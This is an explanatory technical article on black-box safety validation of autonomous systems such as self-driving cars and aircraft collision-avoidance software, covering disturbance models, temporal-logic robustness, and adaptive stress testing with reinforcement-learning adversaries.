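# Black-box verification of autonomous systems using modular reinforcement learning

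## What black-box testing of an autonomous system is

Black-box testing of an autonomous system means running the system in a simulator, changing what happens around it, and looking for runs in which it breaks a safety requirement. The tester does not need to know how the system works internally. Engineers use it to test driving software, collision-avoidance systems for aircraft and ships, and other systems whose failures can kill people.

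A left turn across traffic illustrates the parts of a black-box test. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a self-driving car turning left at a T-junction onto a two-lane road, where traffic already on the road has right of way. The self-driving car is the *system under test*. Its driving program takes in the speeds and turn signals of the other cars, calculates whether there is time to cross, and sets an acceleration. The road and the other cars are its surroundings. Every 0.18 seconds of simulated time, the tester may apply a *disturbance* to another car. A disturbance can slow the car down or speed it up by a medium or major amount, switch its turn signal, or change whether it will turn. The *requirement* is that the self-driving car never collides with another car, and a run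 that ends in a collision is a *violation*.

A *disturbance model* assigns a probability to each disturbance, since some are more common than others. In the left-turn simulation, another car drives on undisturbed with probability 0.976 at each time step. Each medium change of speed has a probability of 0.01, and each of the other four disturbances has a probability of 0.001. Corso and his co-authors had no real driving data for these figures, so they made larger disturbances rarer. Every statement about how likely a collision is depends on that choice.

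In one violation they found, the only other car sped up early on, and the self-driving car had not allowed for it. In another, with four other cars, the last car on the left signaled a turn but drove straight, and the self-driving car began its turn too soon.

### What the tester can see

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Engineers can describe a white-box system analytically or in a formal modelling language. Grey-box access lies between the two. For example, a tester might know that a car's perception uses an image classifier, and use that fact to narrow the search, without having a model of the rest of the system.

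A test is black-box if it doesn't use the system's internals, even when the tester has access to them. The researchers behind the left-turn simulation published its half page of driving rules, but their search doesn't use them. Developers can read every weight in a neural network and can prove properties of small networks from the weights, but according to the survey, networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for such techniques. In shipping, the internals are often hidden for commercial reasons. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, assemble a simulated ship from parts that different suppliers may have built. A supplier can compile its model into machine code that hides the algorithm, so the tester connects the parts only through their inputs and outputs.

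A search method's access to the simulated surroundings is separate from its access to the system under test. Many methods have to read the state of the simulated world after every step, and some have to start the simulator from a state of their choosing, which not every simulator permits. The term "gray-box" can refer to the simulation rather than the system under test. In the documentation of AdaStress, a NASA testing tool hosted on JuliaHub, it means that the search program can sample the environment's random variables directly. By contrast, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search that needs only control of the simulator's random-number generator.

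### Verification, validation and falsification

In the strict sense, *verification* is proof. Sitorus and colleagues formalise it as the claim that every behaviour of a model, for all parameter values and inputs, satisfies the required property. Their formula for testing is the same but covers only a finite selection of parameter values and inputs.

Proof methods work on a mathematical model of the system. Model checking exhaustively explores the model's states and paths, and theorem proving derives the property from stated assumptions. When either succeeds, the result covers the entire model. When a theorem prover fails to find a proof, it remains unknown whether the property holds. The larger difficulty is that exhaustive methods struggle with large and complex state spaces, as Lee and colleagues point out, so users often simplify the model or check only a subset of the system. The proof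 then holds for the simplified model, and someone must argue separately that the real system resembles it.

*Validation* is the process of checking whether a system fulfils its intended purpose in the environment where it will operate. *Falsification*, which is narrower than verification or validation, is the search for at least one violation. Because falsification does not try to cover everything, it scales to much larger systems than proof does, but it generally cannot show that violations are absent.

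Much of the work called "black-box verification" is falsification. Sitorus and colleagues trace the overlap to two literatures. Verification researchers discuss falsification as part of simulation-based verification because it looks for counterexamples to formally stated requirements. Safety validation researchers treat it as one of their own goals because the counterexamples reveal unsafe behaviour in an operating environment. Usage is still unsettled, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, puts both falsification and formal methods under "validation". A reader who sees "black-box verification" in a title should expect a search for violations rather than a proof.

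The search is still worth running because a safety requirement states that some bad event never happens, so a single run that contains the event refutes it. Clean runs, however many, are not comparably strong evidence that the requirement holds unless the tester adds assumptions about how they were chosen.

### Three tasks

Falsification is one of three tasks that the survey by Corso and colleagues distinguishes. All three can be stated in terms of the disturbances $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ applied over a run of $T$ time steps, the run $f(\mathbf{x})$ that the simulator produces from them, and the requirement $\psi$. The run violates the requirement if $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$.

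**Find any violation.** This is falsification:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

**Find the most likely violation.** Among all the disturbance sequences that lead to a violation, the tester wants the one with the highest probability under the disturbance model:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

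If the probability of each disturbance depends only on the current state $s$, then $p(\mathbf{x})$ is the product of the step probabilities $p(x_t \mid s_{t-1})$. In a ten-step run of the left turn with one other car, a sequence with one medium speed-up and nine undisturbed steps has probability $0.01 \times 0.976^9$, or about 0.008. A sequence with two major speed-ups and eight undisturbed steps has probability of about 0.0000008. If both sequences end in a collision and the disturbance model is right, the one with the single speed-up is nearly ten thousand times as likely to happen on a real road.

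**Estimate the violation probability.** The output is a number and not a run:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the run is a violation and 0 otherwise, and the average is over sequences drawn from the disturbance model. For runs that start in state $s$, this average is the violation probability $v(s)$.

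Plain falsification is often too easy to be useful. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid the collision, and a search that accepts any violation may return little else. Searching for the most likely violation ranks such cases lower, but the result is still a poor measure of overall risk. One system might have a single way to fail, with probability 0.001, while another has a thousand separate ways with probability 0.0001 each. The second system's most likely violation is ten times rarer, but the system fails a hundred times as often. Certification requires deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so the relevant quantity is the violation probability.

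### Why random runs waste effort

The simplest test repeatedly runs the simulator with disturbances drawn from the disturbance model and checks for failures. In the left-turn simulation, Corso and colleagues got a collision in 0.8 per cent of such runs with one other car, and in 0.11 per cent, or about one in 900, with four. A tester needs about 2,700 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one collision with four other cars. This may be tolerable for a simple driving program in a fast simulator. A mature system that failed once in a million runs would need about three million runs for the same chance, and these would produce perhaps three violations to study.

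Most of these runs also repeat each other. With one other car, the probability that ten steps pass without a disturbance is $0.976^{10}$, about 78 per cent. Nothing else in the simulator is random, so undisturbed runs that start from the same positions are identical.

Trying each disturbance sequence exactly once would remove the repetition, but there are far too many sequences. With seven options per step, a run of $T$ steps has $7^T$ possible sequences. The collision with one other car came after 1.8 seconds, or ten steps, which allows about 282 million sequences. Four other cars give $7^4 = 2401$ joint options per step. Their collision came after 3.42 seconds, or 19 steps, which allows about $10^{64}$ sequences, too many for even a much faster computer to try.

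A cruder remedy is to make all seven disturbances equally likely. This raised the collision rates to 5 per cent with one other car and 3.3 per cent with four, but the collisions came from accumulated rare disturbances and were extremely unlikely under the disturbance model. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) identifies a second obstacle besides the rarity of failures. A system may fail in several quite different ways, so a method that finds one kind of violation can miss the rest.

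A tester would like a search that learns from earlier runs which disturbances bring the system closer to failure. Robustness, a number that measures how far a run is from breaking the requirement, often guides the search. Reinforcement learning is one way for the search to learn.

### Reinforcement learning with the roles reversed

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward. At each time step, it reads the *state*, a description of the current situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The program improves its policy to make the total reward over a run as large as possible on average.

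In black-box testing, the car's driving program is fixed and the learner controls the surroundings. The learner's actions are the disturbances, and it earns reward when the system under test fails. Usually, the learner would drive the car and lose reward for collisions. The policy learned in black-box testing is called the *adversary*. In the left-turn example, the state consists of each car's position, speed, lane and turn signal. The adversary picks a disturbance, the self-driving car responds, and the simulator advances by 0.18 seconds. This repeats until there is a collision or the run ends.

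A *value function* gives the total reward to expect from a given state onwards. A common variant, $Q(s, x)$, gives the total to expect after applying disturbance $x$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. An adversary that knew $Q$ exactly would only have to pick the disturbance with the largest value. It has to estimate $Q$ instead, and one standard method moves each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{x'} Q(s', x'),$$

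where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose that a collision earns 1 and everything else 0. At first only the step right before a collision gains value. With more runs the step before that gains some, and so on back towards the start, until the adversary can recognise a promising state well ahead of the crash. It also has to pick at random now and then, or it would never try anything new.

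The violation probability $v(s)$ is itself a value function. It uses the same reward of 1 for a violation, without discounting, but the disturbances come from the disturbance model and not from an adversary that wants a crash. If nothing in the simulator is random apart from the disturbances, then

$$v(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, v(s'),$$

with $v = 1$ once a violation has occurred and $v = 0$ when a run has ended safely. If only a medium speed-up (probability 0.01) leads anywhere dangerous, and half of all runs from there end in a collision, then $v(s)$ is 0.005. An adversary might reach a collision from the same state half the time or more, since it can choose the speed-up whenever it likes. So the adversary's success rate is not an estimate of how often the system fails in use.

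According to the survey, reinforcement learning helps with long runs because a policy responds to the current state and never has to represent the whole disturbance sequence. But training may take many simulations and can be brittle. The theory also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and a black box may hide part of it. Sitorus and colleagues, whose adversary steers other ships towards the ship under test, address this by giving the adversary a memory of earlier observations.

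The number of possible states remains a problem even when everything is visible. Corso and colleagues describe each car in the left turn by one of 900 coarse states. Two cars have 810,000 combinations of states, which a computer can handle in a table, but five cars have about 590 trillion.

### Modules

*Modular reinforcement learning* divides such a problem into smaller ones, learns a policy or a value function for each, and combines their outputs into one action. Each learned policy or value function is a *module*. The modules usually share a set of actions but have their own rewards and state descriptions, as *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) sets out. At every time step, each module assigns a numerical preference to each action, and an arbitrator picks one action. In Q-decomposition (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), the arbitrator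 simply adds up the modules' $Q$ values and takes the action with the largest sum. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on this method. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) also classes hierarchical methods as modular, and in many of those one policy decides which of several others acts. When the actions are disturbances, the combining rule is called a *fusion function*. For the left turn, a module might cover the self-driving car and one other car, which brings the problem back to 810,000 combinations but leaves out any collision that takes two other cars to cause.

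## Defining the system boundary, the disturbances and the violation

Before starting a search, a tester decides what belongs to the system, what the adversary may change, and what counts as a violation. Changing any of these decisions can turn a violation into a clean run, or the reverse, even if the system stays the same. The decisions also affect whether the search can be divided into modules. For example, a module that covers one other car needs a simulator that provides that car's position.

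### Where the system ends

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They drew the system boundary around the software alone and treated the pilots, sensors and aircraft as part of the environment. The simulated pilots always obeyed, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one. In one violation, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay. When one pilot began the climb that ACAS X had ordered, that aircraft was already below the other and climbed towards it. If the boundary were wider, the pilot's delay would be part of the system under test, and pilot training would be a possible remedy.

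In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They tested only the driving model, which sets the car's acceleration. The sensors and the tracker, a filter that smooths noisy measurements, were outside the system boundary. The adversary moved the pedestrians and added errors to their measured positions and speeds. These measurements went through the tracker before reaching the driving model, so a better tracker might prevent some collisions without any change to the driving model.

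*Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and Althoff, 2020) uses a much wider boundary, treating the tested car and its simulated road together as the black box. The search supplies the starting position, speed and accelerations of the car ahead, and receives a trajectory. "Black box" can therefore mean one piece of software or the whole simulation, depending on the paper.

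### What the simulator has to offer

| What the simulator offers | What a tester can then use |
|---|---|
| A score at the end of each run | Optimisers that propose a whole disturbance sequence at a time |
| Reset, and advance by one step | Reinforcement learning, which picks disturbances one by one |
| Exact replay | Tree search, even if the simulator hides its state |
| A visible state of the surroundings | Adversaries that react to positions and speeds, and modules for single vehicles |
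| A start from any chosen state | Calculation of the violation probability state by state, and planners that branch off from the middle of earlier runs |

Optimisers require the least from a simulator. Wang and co-authors used one called the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of starting conditions and disturbance sequences, keeps the few with the lowest robustness, shifts its sampling towards them, and repeats. In their survey, Corso and colleagues recommend optimisers when the state is unavailable for technical or privacy reasons. But optimisers have to search over entire sequences, which is hard when runs are long.

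Reinforcement learning also needs some way to tell one situation from another. In the crossing simulation, one of the two adversaries was a neural network that took as input each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. Lee and colleagues could not do the equivalent with ACAS X because the US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied it as a compiled program, which keeps a memory between calls that cannot be read from outside. Their adversary instead chose *seeds*, the numbers that start a random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same disturbance in the same situation, so the list of seeds used so far identifies the situation and can be used to recreate it. After each step, the simulator returns only the probability of the disturbance, whether a violation has occurred, and how near the run came to one. To try a different continuation from step 40, the program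 resets the simulator and reruns the first 40 steps with the same seeds.

Seeds give the adversary poor control. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so a good result with one seed doesn't help the adversary choose the next. In the crossing simulation, Koren and colleagues found that a single seed fixed the movements of both pedestrians at once, which made it hard to steer one without affecting the other. The search also left small sensor errors throughout runs that needed almost none. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), which tested a flight computer, had a further limitation because its learner chose seeds and received its reward per run instead of per step.

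Planning methods build a tree of partial runs and extend the promising ones. According to the survey, most of them need either exact replay or a simulator that can start from a stored state. They also work poorly with randomness that the tester doesn't control, whereas reinforcement learning handles it without special treatment.

A method can treat the system as a black box and still need full access to the simulator. The left-turn search by Corso and colleagues calculates a violation probability for every combined state of the system under test and its surroundings, which requires knowing where each disturbance leads from each state. It would not work on ACAS X, because a tester could place the simulated aircraft anywhere but could not set the software's hidden memory to match.

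### Choosing the disturbances and their probabilities

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) allows disturbances to act on what the system observes, on the system itself, and on how the simulated world changes. In the crossing simulation, the adversary chose two components of acceleration and four measurement errors for each pedestrian at each step.

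To find any violation, a tester needs only a list or range of permitted disturbances. Finding the most likely violation, or estimating the violation probability, requires a disturbance model, which comes from data or expert judgement. Lee and colleagues used both. For encounters between two aircraft, they used a statistical model fitted to radar data from throughout US airspace. For three aircraft, they spaced the starting positions evenly around a circle, pointed every aircraft at the centre, and drew speeds and altitudes uniformly from set ranges. The search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 such encounters. This shows that ACAS X can fail with three aircraft, but it can't be used to estimate how often that would happen, because the encounters don't come from real traffic.

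Even recorded data may need alteration. Wang and his co-authors used drone recordings of German motorways, which followed each car for a median of 13.6 seconds. That was too short for many critical situations to develop, so they took ten seconds of each car's accelerations and artificially extended them by appending the same ten seconds in reverse.

Invented probabilities can put violations in the wrong order. Suppose that one collision in the left turn needs a single medium speed-up (probability 0.01) and another needs a single misleading signal (0.001). Under these probabilities, the speed-up collision is about ten times as likely. If the true probability of the misleading signal were 0.02, the signal collision would be about twice as likely, and a search for the most likely violation would have returned the wrong one. Errors also multiply along a run. If a collision needs three disturbances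 and each probability is ten times too low, the collision appears a thousand times rarer than it is. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses the same seven disturbances and the same probability of driving on undisturbed, so agreement between the two studies would not show that the probabilities are right.

Many models also treat the disturbances at successive steps as independent. Under the left-turn figures, two major slowdowns in a row have a probability of one in a million. This makes sustained braking look far rarer than it is, because a driver who brakes hard is usually still braking 0.18 seconds later.

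Leaving out people's reactions can cause the opposite error. The simulated pedestrians hold their course on average whatever the car does, so they are as likely to veer towards it as away from it. Some of the near-collisions with ACAS X happened when one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these to be even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots get an early alert about nearby traffic, which the simulation did not include.

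Testers sometimes choose the probabilities so that failures occur. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* sets the sensor noise of a simulated car "to ensure a reasonable failure rate". In 707 million simulations of one intersection scenario, there were 1,028 failures, or 1.45 per million. In another scenario, the rate was 757 per million. These rates are precise, but they describe a car with invented noise. They are still useful for comparing search methods, since every method faces the same noise.

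A tester without data can at least use several plausible disturbance models to recalculate the probabilities of the violations already found. This shows whether their ranking by probability depends on the choice of model, and it needs no new simulation if the disturbances determine the run.

### Writing the requirement

A program cannot check a requirement as vague as "the aircraft must keep a safe distance", so testers commonly use *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its statements are built from comparisons such as "speed is below 90", combined with "and", "or" and "not". Temporal operators specify whether a condition must hold *always* (□), *eventually* (◇) or *until* another condition holds (U), with time limits if needed. Wang and his co-authors give the example of a traffic rule that forbids overtaking on the right except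 in congestion. This rule is easy to write in temporal logic but hard to build into a reward, because it depends on a sequence of events.

The survey's example for aircraft is that two of them must never be both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. With $d_h$ and $d_v$ for the two separations, this is

$$\Box\, \neg\,(d_h < 500 \;\wedge\; d_v < 100).$$

Robustness turns the formula into a number. Each comparison gives the margin by which it holds, negative if it fails. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over the run, and "eventually" the largest. The aircraft requirement amounts to "at every moment, $d_h$ is at least 500 or $d_v$ is at least 100", so its robustness is

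$$\rho = \min_t \, \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big).$$

Take a run with just two recorded moments. The right-hand column divides each margin by its own threshold, 500 or 100 feet.

| Separation in feet (horizontal, vertical) | Robustness in feet | Robustness after division |
|---|---|---|
| (600, 80) | max(100, −20) = 100 | max(0.2, −0.2) = 0.2 |
| (480, 90) | max(−20, −10) = −10 | max(−0.04, −0.1) = −0.04 |
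| Whole run (the minimum) | −10 | −0.04 |

The run is a violation with or without the division, because dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign. But the division changes which separation determines the score, from the vertical separation when the score is in feet to the horizontal separation.

The choice of units can also change which safe run looks more dangerous. Suppose one pair of aircraft comes no closer than (650, 60) and another no closer than (300, 190). In feet, their scores are 150 and 90, so a search would concentrate on the pair at (300, 190). After division, the scores are 0.3 and 0.9, so it would concentrate on the pair at (650, 60). The divided scores are probably the better guide here, because an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute takes 3.6 seconds to lose 90 feet, while two aircraft closing at 300 feet per second cover 150 feet in half a second.

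*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a positive robustness value means the run satisfies the requirement and a negative value means the run violates it, so robustness is safe to use as a test. Other measures of closeness may lack this property. Lee and colleagues guided their search by the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point. At (480, 90) that distance is about 488 feet, and the run is a violation. An aircraft that passes 150 feet directly above another is much closer but violates no requirement. Lee and colleagues' simulator checked for violations separately, so the distance could misdirect the search but could not produce a false violation.

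Rescaling has its own problems. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example requirement that involves a car's speed and its engine's revolutions per minute. Dividing by the range of the larger quantity turned a margin of 45 into about 0.02, which suggested a near-violation when the speed was far from its limit. The paper proposes taking the range from the relevant part of the requirement instead, but according to the survey, a tester may not know these ranges in advance.

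Another approach maps every margin to the interval from −1 to 1 with the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out for large values. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) does this because conditions such as $x \ge 10$ and $x \ge 10^7$ are equally impossible for a signal that stays between −3 and 3, yet their margins differ by orders of magnitude. However, the mapping makes it hard to tell in a search which run is closer to the threshold, because margins of −7 and −13 both become almost exactly −1.

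No scaling helps if the requirement is wrong. Koren and colleagues counted any collision with a pedestrian as a violation. In two of their three scenarios, the search found pedestrians who walked into the car's path and turned towards it, and the researchers blamed the pedestrians. In the third, they blamed the car, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road. They concluded that the requirement should cover only collisions the car is responsible for, which calls for a formal definition of responsibility.

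Wang and his co-authors avoided some unavoidable collisions by restricting where runs could start. The car ahead had to be at least

$$\frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2a_{\max}} + v_f\,\delta$$

away, where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading cars, $a_{\max}$ is the maximum braking of 10 m/s², and $\delta$ is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For a car at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, that comes to 34 metres.

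### Who writes the requirement

*ROVER* (Sakano, An et al., 2025) separates the people who write the requirements from the people who build the system. A *regulator* sets the rules in plain language, translates them into signal temporal logic and collects recorded runs of the robot's policy. The regulator cannot look inside the policy and scores only its behaviour. For each rule, the regulator scores the robustness of all the runs together, the worst run, and the average severity of the violations. The *designer*, who has access to the policy, receives these scores with recommendations, changes the reward and retrains the policy. The regulator then scores the new policy against the same rules.

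The tests used a driver in the video game Mario Kart and a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, with three rules each. One game rule required a car that left the track to return within 60 time steps. The original driver satisfied this rule in 8 per cent of runs, and the retrained driver in 99 per cent, but the worst run had a robustness of −19 both before and after retraining. Obedience to the speed limit rose from 30 to 83 per cent, and the share of robot runs without long, sharp turns rose from 9 to 36 per cent.

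The paper reports an average improvement of 43.8 per cent across the six rules. That figure counts a gain of 53 points for the rule on sharp turns, but the paper's table shows 27. With the table's value, the average gain is 39.5 percentage points. For the physical robot, the abstract reports a 27 per cent improvement in smooth navigation, but the account of the experiment describes only a smoother path.

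ROVER checks runs without searching for bad ones. In the game, the track and conditions stayed fixed, and the runs differed only because the driver's choices were partly random. Sakano and colleagues leave rare events and coverage to other methods, and an adversary could supply the runs that their regulator scores. Units are again a problem when the regulator combines several rules, because its overall safety score is a weighted sum of robustness values, which Sakano and colleagues warn have no common scale across rules. The weights therefore have to correct for units as well as express importance, even when no rules conflict.

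### When the system is a language-model agent

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, such as which file to open or message to send. The system under test would normally include the model, its standing instructions and the software that carries out its actions. Disturbances could be user requests, the contents of web pages, or faulty results from a tool. A disturbance model is hard to obtain because the possible texts are practically unlimited. Another language model can assign a probability to a text, but that measures how likely the model is to write it, which may differ greatly from how often users would send it. Replay is also harder if the agent picks its words at random, because the tester has to fix the seed or repeat each run. If an outside company hosts the model, it may also change the model between tests.

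Some requirements still suit temporal logic, such as "never delete a file outside the project folder", which a program can check against a log of the agent's actions. No such check exists for "never give dangerous advice", so a tester may use a second language model to score each run. That score replaces robustness, but a negative score is not guaranteed to mean a violation.

Suppose that one run in a thousand is a real violation, and that the judge catches every violation but also flags 1 per cent of acceptable runs. Out of 10,000 random runs, it would flag about 110, only 10 of them real violations. An adversary trained on the judge's score can make this worse, because it earns the same reward for misleading the judge as for making the agent fail. People therefore need to check a sample of the flagged runs and a sample of the runs that the judge passed, since in practice the judge may also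 miss violations.

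## Training one adversary to find violations

The undivided method trains a single adversary that controls every disturbance in the simulation. It is the baseline for modular methods, because dividing the search is worthwhile only if it does better than one adversary given the same number of simulations.

The best-known version is *adaptive stress testing*, which Lee and colleagues used on ACAS X. It looks for the most likely violation. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the loop:

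1. The adversary picks a disturbance.
2. The simulator applies it, lets the system under test respond, and advances by one time step.
3. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a violation has occurred.
4. A reward function turns these outputs into a number, which the learner uses to improve its later choices.

The loop repeats until a violation occurs or the run reaches its time limit. Then a new run begins.

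### The reward

The adversary should look for a violation first and for a likely one second. Lee and colleagues use this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a violation} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a nonnegative bonus, and the *miss distance* $d$ measures how near the run came to a violation. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so every step lowers the adversary's total reward, and a rare disturbance lowers it more than a common one.

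The reward uses a logarithm because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, while the probability of a disturbance sequence is a product. Adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the product, so the violation with the highest total is also the most probable one. This requires no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). If later rewards counted for less, the adversary could reduce the penalty for a rare disturbance by delaying it.

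This example uses three ten-step runs of the left turn with one other car, the probabilities given earlier, and natural logarithms. In the undisturbed run, the other car passes 3 metres away.

| Run | Sum of log-probabilities | Total with no bonus | Total with a bonus of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance, no collision | −0.24 | −3.24 | −3.24 |
| One medium speed-up, collision | −4.82 | −4.82 | 95.18 |
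| Two major speed-ups, collision | −14.01 | −14.01 | 85.99 |

The collision with one medium speed-up has a total 9.19 higher than the collision with two major ones, whatever the bonus. But with no bonus, the safe run has the highest total, so a perfect learner would return it. Measuring the miss distance in centimetres would happen to fix this, because the safe run's penalty would then be 300 instead of 3.

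According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, the bonus is generally 0. That can work for ACAS X if the miss distance is in feet. Two aircraft that never have a near-collision stay at least 100 feet apart, so the adversary loses at least 100 at the end of every safe run. One of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues describe has a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which reduces the adversary's reward by only about 40.

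For the left turn, a tester can calculate a sufficient bonus. Ten steps of the rarest disturbance reduce the total reward by about 69, so a bonus of 70 ranks every ten-step collision above every safe run. This reduction has no limit when disturbances follow a bell curve, because the logarithms of their probability densities can fall without bound. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a variant that subtracts a constant from every run without a violation and adds an optional term to rank those runs. With a large enough constant, the choice of units matters much less.

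The last line of Lee and colleagues' derivation of the reward mistakenly replaces the sum of logarithms with the product of probabilities without changing the bonus or the miss distance. This preserves the order among violations but changes how a violation compares with a safe run, so a tester should choose the bonus based on the sum of logarithms.

The reward does not depend on how severe a violation is, so once the adversary has found one, it can increase its total reward only by finding a more likely one.

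### Tree search

Many reinforcement-learning methods can maximise this total. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) lists tree search, deep reinforcement learning and a combination called go-explore among the methods that earlier papers used.

For ACAS X, Lee and colleagues chose *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the choices it has tried. Their adversary chooses random seeds, so each branch of the tree is a seed. Every run starts at the root and follows branches that have done well. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point and continues with random seeds to the end. It then adds up the reward and updates the average for each branch it followed. At each point along the way, the search takes the seed with the largest value of

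$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total after that seed, $N$ is the number of visits to the point, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried the seed there, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Lee and colleagues set $c$ to 100. After 2,000 visits, a seed tried once gets an extra 276, and a seed tried ten times gets 87. Seeds with few trials therefore get further chances even after a poor start.

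The supply of seeds is practically endless, and a search that always tried new ones could never identify the good ones. The algorithm therefore adds a new seed at a given point in the search only while the number already tried there is below $0.5 N^{0.85}$, where $N$ is the number of runs that have reached that point. At the root, this allows about 320 seeds in 2,000 runs.

Tree search suits ACAS X because it needs no access to the simulator's state. It also keeps the best run found so far, so a violation that turns up in the random part of a run is not lost. Its main limitation is that each search covers one starting situation, so the tester has to start again with an empty tree for each new encounter between aircraft.

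Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs each and up to 50 one-second steps per run. They found a near-collision in 18 of the encounters, but found none using random runs for the same computing time. The starting positions came from a distribution that favours dangerous encounters, and the adversary chose what happened next, so the 18 per cent is not an accident rate. In the other 82 encounters, either no near-collision was possible or the search missed one.

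With three aircraft, the search exposed a flaw in how ACAS X coordinates its instructions. The aircraft exchange messages in pairs to settle which one climbs and which descends. In some runs, all three received conflicting messages and the same vertical instruction, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. That makes the result less novel, but it is still good evidence that the search can find real design faults, because it found this one without being told where to look.

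A variation on the method compares two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, in parallel simulators with the same seeds. The adversary gained the bonus if ACAS X had a near-collision and lost it if TCAS did. They searched 2,700 encounters, kept the ten best runs from each, and found 28 near-collisions from 10 encounters. When they swapped the two systems to look for cases where TCAS did worse, they found 39 from 22 encounters. The number of encounters is the better measure, because ten runs from one encounter may be nearly identical. ACAS X also did better in large simulation studies, where its near-collision risk was 17 to 54 per cent lower than that of TCAS.

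### Neural-network adversaries

A tree stores results for particular sequences of choices, whereas a neural network can generalise from them to situations the adversary has never encountered. To do this, the network needs a description of each situation from the simulator.

A *deep Q-network* takes the state as input and outputs an estimated $Q$ for each possible disturbance. Because the network can train repeatedly on stored steps from old runs, it needs relatively few new simulations. However, Corso and colleagues explain in their survey that it cannot handle large or continuous sets of disturbances. It suits the left turn with one other car, where it would have seven outputs, but not a pedestrian whose acceleration can take any value in a range.

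*Policy-gradient* methods handle continuous disturbances. The network outputs a disturbance directly, or the mean and variance of a bell curve from which the adversary draws one. Training makes a disturbance more probable if a high total reward followed it. The totals depend partly on luck, so the updates are noisy, and one bad update can ruin a good policy. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) limit how far the policy can move at once. Under a common PPO setting, the learner gains nothing by making a successful disturbance more than 20 per cent more probable in one update. These methods also discard old runs, so they may need many simulations.

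*Actor-critic* methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates the expected total reward from each state. The first network, the actor, learns from whether a disturbance led to a better or worse result than the critic's estimate. This comparison removes some of the noise from training. Some of these methods, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can also train on stored runs.

In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) made early use of a deep Q-network and an actor-critic method to test models against requirements written in signal temporal logic. The adversary chose each input after seeing the system's latest outputs, whereas an optimiser that proposes a whole sequence in advance cannot react to them.

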